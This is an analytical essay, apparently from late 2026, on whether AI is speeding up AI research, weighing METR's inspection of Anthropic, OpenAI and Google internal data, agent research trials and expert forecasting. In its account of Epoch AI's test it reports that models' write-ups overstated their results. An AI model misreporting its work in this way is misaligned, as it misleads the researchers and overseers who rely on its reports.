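METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but this estimate was subjective and very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The people METR interviewed said that AI sped up research mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

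One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is a reason for caution when a single insider gives a confident figure.

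METR's doubling and Anthropic's August statement also measure different things. Anthropic had compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR compared the improvement of its models with an earlier period. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the remaining 20% would have happened anyway and has to be removed before the two can be compared. With a pace of twice the old rate, the factor due to AI is

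$$\frac{2}{1 + 0.2 \times (2-1)} \approx 1.7$$

The same calculation for the rest of METR's range gives:

| Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace without AI's share of the increase | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

AI must have been helping to some extent before October 2025, so these factors are somewhat too low. Even so, someone can accept METR's headline and still believe that AI had not quite doubled Anthropic's progress. METR objected that the August report made the remaining distance sound larger than the private evidence suggested.

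Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. By Redwood Research's formula, even if researchers really worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be only about three times as fast. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would require them to work only about three and a half times as fast.

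The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a more ordinary explanation, that greater inputs account for much of the gain. METR's finding about training computing addresses this only partly, because a laboratory can also hire more researchers and give them more computing power for experiments. On Redwood's formula, doubling both researchers and computing power for experiments would raise overall progress to about 1.7 times its former rate without any help from AI, if adding researchers has the same effect as speeding them up. That figure is a rough upper limit, because Anthropic was also growing before October 2025, and some of that growth only made up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Inputs can therefore explain the acceleration only if they grew unusually fast. METR saw the staff numbers and presumably took them into account in its 80% figure, but outsiders would need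 the same numbers to repeat the calculation.

The cause of any acceleration in Anthropic's progress matters a great deal for predicting what happens next, though not for judging whether progress has sped up. If better AI speeds up research, each new model should make the next arrive sooner, at least until something else limits research. An acceleration that came from hiring lasts only as long as the company can keep expanding unusually fast.

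### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where its findings depended on redacted material. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

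Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, since a method that doubled a company's pace would be very valuable to its rivals. But it would justify hiding almost any good evidence of acceleration, so the public would have the least evidence when the claim is most important. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

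METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. Zvi, by contrast, takes the redacted evidence to be stronger than what METR published. Some of it may well have persuaded METR's staff, but they do not describe it as decisive.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Anyone who extrapolates the acceleration into 2027 is therefore relying on the part of METR's work that was least certain and hardest to check.

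METR listed reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data on everyday work as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be an acceleration of 1.6 times. Epoch AI's trend for the best models from any company has been 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests that Anthropic's earlier growth was not especially slow, but the comparison is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks.

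If Anthropic advanced by 29 points a year while the best public scores in the industry rose by about 14, some of its gain may have come from catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods its rivals have already proved and so improve faster than the field as a whole. Part of the difference comes from unreleased models, which only Anthropic's figures include. A similar inspection of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help show how much of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic.

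The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and noted that the AECI had sometimes understated how quickly models' real-world effects were growing. Further automation of research could add to the acceleration.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

When METR published its report, Anthropic was about to hold an initial public offering that KSL says could be the largest ever. Investors would like to hear that the company's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago. Tom's Hardware had made a similar point about the June figures, which were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

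On 12 September, a month into METR's inspection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities less quickly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The call went only partly against Anthropic's interest, which limits the extra credibility that some people give such warnings. In June the company had said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, so the call required little of it unless others agreed. Evidence of acceleration also makes the case for a slowdown more urgent, so the share sale and the call both gave Anthropic a reason to want a high figure for acceleration.

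Anthropic's safety policy gave it a reason to want a low number, because a company that admits crossing its own threshold has to explain how it will respond. In August, Anthropic chose the public wording that sounded further from two. Since it has reasons to want both a high number and a low one, we can't correct its statements by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates.

METR's interests are easier to weigh. It is funded by donations and takes nothing from AI companies for its work except access to models. More importantly, its staff had not expected what they found, and a report of acceleration is stronger evidence when it comes from investigators who expected little and changed their minds after seeing the data. METR also published conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, including that the August report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic controlled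 the timing and the material. McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it anticipated further acceleration, so it probably had a good idea of what METR would find.

### The people who had expected less

Several of the forecasters who knew most about AI research had expected a much smaller effect. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Redwood's formula converts the 1.6 figure to a gain of about 20% in overall progress, within Greenblatt's range.

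Like Redwood, the forecasters inferred a laboratory's speed from an engineer's through a series of steps. Each step is sensible, but an error in any of them carries through to the final estimate, and the forecasters had no direct measurement of a laboratory's overall pace to check it against until METR's inspection. The top of Greenblatt's range, 1.3, is the bottom of the range METR considered unsurprising, so his forecast may have been only slightly wrong, though METR's central estimate makes a larger error more likely.

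Zvi was surprised that anyone found METR's report surprising. People with inside information had been saying for months that progress was speeding up and that little time was left, and Zvi thought outsiders should have assumed that the hidden data showed this. Zvi therefore made only small revisions in response to the report, having made the large ones earlier, and regards a large revision now as a sign of an earlier mistake.

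Anthropic's private estimate in August was close to what METR found by October, and more accurate than the careful outside forecasts. But outsiders could not simply have believed the insiders at the time, because the insiders gave such different numbers. In 2026 an outsider could have heard from Anthropic or its staff that AI had less than doubled the company's progress, that it made researchers four times as productive, and that engineers merged eight times as much code. Each figure measured something different. Only the first was an estimate of overall progress, and it was nearly right. Treating either of the others as a measure of the company's pace would have greatly overstated it.

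The general warnings were also weaker evidence than Zvi suggests. Leaders of AI companies had predicted rapid acceleration in earlier years, and it did not always arrive on schedule, so outsiders had good reason to wait for a measurement. But they waited too long if they ignored the specific estimates in Anthropic's system cards as well as the general warnings.

### Why the dates moved

The AI Futures Project made the largest well-documented revision, five days after METR's report. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest forecast among them had given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

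The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This evidence is empirical, although readers have to trust METR for much of it, but a 2027 forecast also requires an argument about what happens next. If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, there would be only a little over two years' worth of progress at the old pace by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's date therefore requires either that little remained to be done or that the pace will keep rising as AI takes over more of the research. METR considered further acceleration a serious risk, but its evidence on bottlenecks was the weakest part of the report.

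Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating the trend in Anthropic's internal figures on the automation of research. Zvi quotes the projection, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This is a change from the spring, when Todd judged that AI was helping researchers noticeably but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

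Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If several forecasters move their dates because they have read METR's report, the new dates reflect how they interpret it but add no further measurements of Anthropic, so treating them as separate evidence would count the report twice. An outsider who has already allowed for the report should give some weight to the forecasters' reasoning and much less to how many of them revised their dates.

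Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed his mind on more independent grounds. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

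Patel's evidence is easier to verify than METR's. Anyone with the training can read a published proof, and a computer can often check it, so readers don't have to trust a company's account of its own productivity. Its weakness is the analogy between mathematics and AI research, which Pachocki also drew, because ideas for training a model are much harder to check than proofs. METR's evidence concerns AI research directly, but most of it is not public. The two complement each other, because a fault in Anthropic's data would not affect the proofs.

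Ege Erdil, who has long expected automation to take longer than many of his colleagues do, still gave much later dates in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. This forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's measurement. At twice the old pace, the period from late 2026 to 2040 would bring about 27 years' worth of earlier progress, so Erdil could accept the doubling and still think that a great deal of work remains. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how much progress is still needed and whether faster research will accelerate further research, and METR's estimate of the current speed doesn't settle either question.

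## How AI performs on everyday research work

METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic comes from benchmark scores, and a sceptic can accept all of those scores and still doubt that they measure real work. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, made the best-supported case for that doubt in November 2026, using figures OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it.

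### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Estimates of the longest task AI can complete usually start from METR's graph. Todd extended the graph with Anthropic's capability index and concluded that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario projected that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months.

Naam finds that at OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google the figure is about 9 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's own, lower number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's figure, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times Naam's figure. The *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too long.

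At METR's current rate of growth, a 33-fold gap would close in about 21 months, or roughly five doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's graph and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI was close. Whether the chart is a good answer depends on what OpenAI counted as a task and as a success.

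### What OpenAI measured

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

The November report gives success rates for agents working on their own. OpenAI published figures for two bands of task length, and these are enough for a rough calculation of time horizons. In March, the odds of success halved when tasks became twice as long. In October they fell by only 37%. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, and each band is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

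| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon grew about fivefold a year, which is at the low end of METR's range for benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew. This estimate is less certain because it lies far below the shortest band in the calculation, but it agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth. Naam is therefore probably right that agents are not becoming reliable nearly as fast as the graphs suggest. This doesn't mean their performance on everyday work is improving slowly in general, because their success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

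On METR's benchmark the two horizons have risen together, so the flat 80% horizon in everyday work is a real difference from the benchmark. One likely reason is that many everyday failures have little to do with task length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions but 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If 15% of requests failed regardless of length, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

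OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The agents have improved more than the table shows if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and less if researchers have learned to avoid work that agents do badly. Without a fixed set of tasks, we can't tell which effect is larger.

### Whether the two kinds of length are comparable

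METR and OpenAI define an hour of work differently. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timed people who were new to the projects. Naam estimates that someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the difference in units explains up to a tenfold gap between the two organisations' figures. The remaining factor of three or four corresponds to seven to nine months of progress at METR's current rate.

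The error could also go the other way. When METR had an AI model estimate how long its own staff's tasks would have taken, the estimates were mostly longer than people's. If OpenAI's classifier has the same bias, its "16-minute" tasks take less than 16 minutes, and the gap is larger than Naam thinks. OpenAI could check by timing researchers as they do a random sample of these tasks without AI.

Success is also easier to achieve on a benchmark than in everyday work. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to score solutions to real programming problems. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions written by recent agents. If that held for other tasks, a model that passed 80% of the tests would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time.

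Part of the factor of 33 comes from comparing a record of use with an extrapolation. The extrapolated figure of nearly nine hours is far above the 3.1 hours at 80% success that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. A direct comparison is possible for March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. METR measured an 80% horizon of 54 minutes for that model, while OpenAI's internal figures imply about 13 minutes. At 50% success, METR's horizon is 5.7 hours and OpenAI's is 51 minutes. If OpenAI's researchers were using GPT-5.4 or something like it, METR's horizons were about four to seven times as long, a gap small enough that the difference in background knowledge could explain it.

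Naam has therefore shown that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not justify leaving an agent alone for nine hours. The exact factor of 33 is much less certain.

Agents that often fail can still be valuable if researchers can easily spot the failures. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's research staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that they think agents multiply output per person by about 1.7 (1/0.6). By Redwood Research's formula, the computing answer implies a multiple of about 1.3. These estimates rest on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they are far lower than the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack poll.

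### Google's executives and Google's report

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that there has been no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also finds that AI has automated some parts of the work but that humans remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another Russian news report, gives some of the evidence from Google. The company asked 12 senior managers and specialists for their views. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but staff had delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were too few months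 of data to confirm or rule out an acceleration of that size.

That same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later told the Financial Times that this had contributed to Gemini 4's gains and to faster releases. He gave no details and also credited investments made six or seven months earlier. The executives' remarks don't strictly contradict the report, because AI can help build Gemini without making its progress much faster. But the report states how much has changed, while the remarks would be true if AI had helped by almost any amount.

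In Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, anonymous staff with access to Gemini 4 made the same complaint as Naam, saying that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. Google disputed this, and another employee said that rigorous tests had shown no such weakness on messy code. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but both sides evidently thought that performance at work was a separate question from benchmark scores.

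OpenAI's figures for its models' overall progress also show less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is loose because the two indices cover different periods and models, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's rate of progress has doubled.

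### Giving agents a whole research problem

Most of the tasks in these company records are pieces of a project that a person has planned. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents whole research problems, taken from the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

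Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing ideas on small or artificial datasets. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

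Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A conference rejection can also be bad luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers. Luck is a less plausible explanation here because the scores were so low and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and found nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study shows what agents could not do in the summer of 2026.

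Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test with a more objective measure of success. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their improvement could reflect either better research ability or just that information.

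### What a dollar buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

Results like these depend on how much the agents are allowed to spend. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that accounts for the budget and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Progress on the speedrun is fairly cheap to check, and at least one method from it, the Muon optimiser, is now widely used elsewhere.

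METR first estimated what human improvement costs. Two frequent contributors suggested that cutting training time by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It then let agents try to improve a record from March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget *x* at which it and a human would make equal progress:

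$$g(x) = \frac{x}{2500}$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the percentage improvement the agent achieves after spending *x* dollars. The agent gives better value than the human below the horizon and worse value above it.

The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $3,000, the agent had cut training time by 1.2%, or about one second. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. METR thought only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

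Running an agent twice doesn't double its gain. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly collects the improvements within its reach but can't get the rest, however long it continues. This may explain why agents sometimes look much better in other settings. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had spent months tuning a small model by hand, and that an agent took a single night to find improvements he had missed. One person's project probably has more easy improvements left than a contest where many people have already looked for them.

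METR's cost figures are rough because its software let agents run many wasteful experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks more efficient software would not change the horizons dramatically. The contest also measures agents working alone, while most researchers work with them, and a person and an agent together may do much better than either could separately. The results are still evidence against the idea that by mid-2026 agents could greatly speed up AI research by themselves.

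### Proofs and discoveries

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic problem in logic needs exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared that month.

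These results avoid several of the usual objections to benchmarks. Nobody designed the problems to suit AI, experts had tried to solve them for decades, and the models couldn't have memorised answers that didn't exist. Computers checked several of the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-verifiable proofs. The results also make it hard to argue that AI lacks original ideas. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The algorithm's human authors wrote that its main ideas came entirely from AI.

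A list of successes is weaker evidence about pace, because companies have little reason to publish their failures. In a more systematic study for METR in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time to see whether language models had raised the rate. Unlike a list of famous proofs, such records allow comparison with an earlier rate. But discoveries differ enormously in importance, and their number can also rise because more people are looking. The study also came out two months before the first of the autumn proofs, so it can't include the most striking results.

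In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam says he expects superhuman AI in fields whose answers a machine can check. He cites OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as an example, and doesn't regard such proofs as a problem for his argument. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

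### Whether checkable answers explain the difference

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, helped lead the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and Bommasani co-wrote it, so the study is part of the basis for their view rather than independent confirmation of it.

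A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose that an AI has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt and makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

With a proof checker, discarding the failed attempts and keeping the successful one takes almost no effort. If the product is a research paper instead, the same process yields about five good papers and 495 bad ones, and an expert has to read them all. An AI can therefore solve a problem that people had failed to solve for forty years, because one success among many attempts is enough, and still be a poor choice for an unsupervised half-hour task, where the first attempt has to work.

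Dividing tasks into verifiable and open-ended ones reconciles most of the evidence, but it is too crude. A computer can measure success in both Epoch AI's test and the NanoGPT speedrun, yet agents did poorly in both. The time and computation needed for each check fit the results better. Formal proofs can be checked quickly, while testing ideas for pretraining a frontier model takes a lot of computation. A NanoGPT improvement falls in between, because training times vary by chance and each check therefore needs many runs. Judging whether a research question was worth asking can take months, and experts may still disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have spent far more on their proofs than the thousands of dollars available to Epoch AI's models, so a larger budget might narrow the gap.

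The claim that the chasm is growing has less support. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents at only one point in time, so their study can't show a trend. OpenAI's internal figures are mixed. Agents have improved quickly on tasks of several hours, but the length of task they complete reliably has hardly increased. AI research includes both kinds of work. If writing and testing code takes very little effort, researchers can try more ideas, and progress may speed up even though people still choose the ideas. OpenAI's staff said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models, but one pretraining researcher credited an agent with important ones.

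### Results that would change the picture

OpenAI's next reports could settle much of the dispute over reliability. If the 80% horizon on its internal tasks grows at METR's benchmark rate, it will rise from 16 minutes in October 2026 to nearly two hours a year later. If it grows as slowly as it seems to have since March, it will still be under half an hour. Growth to nearly two hours, on a similar mix of tasks, would be strong evidence against Naam's view. A horizon still under half an hour would be evidence against using benchmark horizons as a guide to unsupervised work.

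If agents began to pass the test that Kirgis and colleagues devised, with the original authors accepting the agents' papers on a fair number of unpublished questions, that would also weaken Naam's position and the view that open-ended research is a lasting barrier. A single acceptance would be weak evidence, because conference reviews vary so much.

The case that AI will speed up its own development would be weaker if new models kept proving theorems but, even with generous budgets, still couldn't match human training methods invented after the models' training data ends. It would also be weaker if expenditure horizons on problems like NanoGPT stayed flat over several generations of models. Further famous proofs would do little to settle the argument, because both sides already expect them.

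## What the cases show about when to trust experts

In each of the seven disputes covered so far, someone claimed that AI was progressing quickly or speeding up, and someone else had data that suggested otherwise. The table compares the disputes and marks the unsettled questions.

| Case | Claim | Sceptical analysis | What later evidence showed | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2016–2021 | Most surveyed researchers said their area had sped up | Charts showed breaks only in images and speech, and costs looked set to halt progress | Language models improved enormously, and spending kept growing | Language models' results across many tasks |
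| Benchmark forecasts | AI experts expected higher scores than superforecasters did | Superforecasters expected small gains | Both were too low, superforecasters by more | Scores on the due dates. Distant dates: **unsettled** |
| Time horizons | Task lengths have grown faster since 2024 | A curve fitted to the same data was already flattening | New models soon passed the curve's ceiling | New measurements. Whether growth is still speeding up: **unsettled** |
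| Pretraining | "There is no wall" | Pretraining had stalled | Loss barely moved until 2026, then fell quickly; products improved throughout | OpenAI's loss figures. Whether 2026 was only a recovery: **unsettled** |
| Researchers' own output | AI makes people much more productive | In a 2025 trial, AI slowed down programmers who thought it had sped them up | AI now helps more, by an unknown amount | The trial, for its own tasks. The gain in 2026: **unsettled** |
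| Anthropic's progress | AI is speeding up the company's research | An outside forecaster predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times | Models were improving about twice as fast, though 1.3 times remained plausible | METR's inspection. Exact size and cause: **unsettled** |
| Everyday research work | Benchmarks suggest that AI can work alone for many hours | At OpenAI, AI reliably completes only tasks of about 16 minutes | Success on longer tasks rose quickly, but reliability hardly rose | Nothing yet: **unsettled** |

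In every case that was settled, new measurements settled it. For example, Sam Altman disputed Gary Marcus's claim that pretraining had hit a wall, and outsiders had little way of telling who was right until OpenAI published its pretraining losses two years later.

Both sides were mostly right about what they had observed and made their mistakes when they extrapolated from it. Constantin's charts of language tasks were accurate in 2017 but did not indicate what language models would later do. The employees who told reporters about Orion described OpenAI's pretraining correctly, but anyone who concluded that AI as a whole would stall was wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had noticed a real change of pace but did not foresee that progress would be greatest in language tasks.

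A programmer who says that AI saved an hour has observed only how long the task took with AI, and has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The programmers in METR's trial, who misjudged work they had just done, are therefore only an apparent exception. "We merge eight times as much code" is an observation, "AI has made us four times as productive" is an estimate that relies on a guess about productivity without AI, and "AI will replace our best researchers in 2027" is a forecast. One person may make all three claims in the same interview and sound equally sure of each.

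Seven disputes are too few to estimate a success rate for experts. They are also unusual, because in most disputes the two sides never publish enough for later evidence to test their claims. But the pattern fits what psychologists have found about expert judgement in other fields.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and the economy, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the experts made about 28,000 predictions and on average did only slightly better than random guessing. They did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. More sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin, as Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

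Some of the experts were clearly better than others. Collins says the better group, known as foxes, were more willing to change their minds when surprised, more likely to remember their mistakes, and better at seeing the case for other outcomes. If the same is true of AI, that favours trusting people like Steinhardt, who published his forecasts and then scored them, and Constantin, who corrected a conclusion within weeks.

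The economist Bryan Caplan thought the study was too hard on experts. In a defence published by Econlib (2005), he objected that Tetlock's sample was severely selected. Collins adds that hard questions and a short list of possible answers helped the random guesser. The list left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so the random guesser benefited from the knowledge used to choose sensible options.

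Simple rules have done well in other fields too. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. A mechanical rule was more accurate than the human experts in 63 studies and less accurate in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In another study they describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a model always gives the same answer when given the same information.

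AI researchers' forecasts can be inconsistent too. Sarma and colleagues note that in one large survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to explain. Companies would need some time to put such machines to work, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks.

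A rule fitted to old data can also stop working when conditions change, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge. METR's trend line from 2019 understated progress once reasoning models arrived. Experts can help most at such times, because they may know that a new method works before it has affected any trend. In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor expected rapid gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, which nobody could have predicted from earlier scores alone.

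### Whether experts can learn from their mistakes

Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A stock picker meets neither, because any reliable public clue would already have changed the price.

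Researchers who train AI models also meet both conditions for part of their job. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as computing increases, and a small experiment can show within hours or days whether a change has helped. Their hunches that a training run is going badly, or that a new method works, therefore deserve a good deal of trust.

The same researcher has had almost no practice at predicting when AI will outperform every professional, because that will happen at most once and the feedback may take decades. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks and little at others, and they think it is the norm. They warn that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may become overconfident about long-term ones. Both the professionals and the people observing them find it hard to tell where that skill ends.

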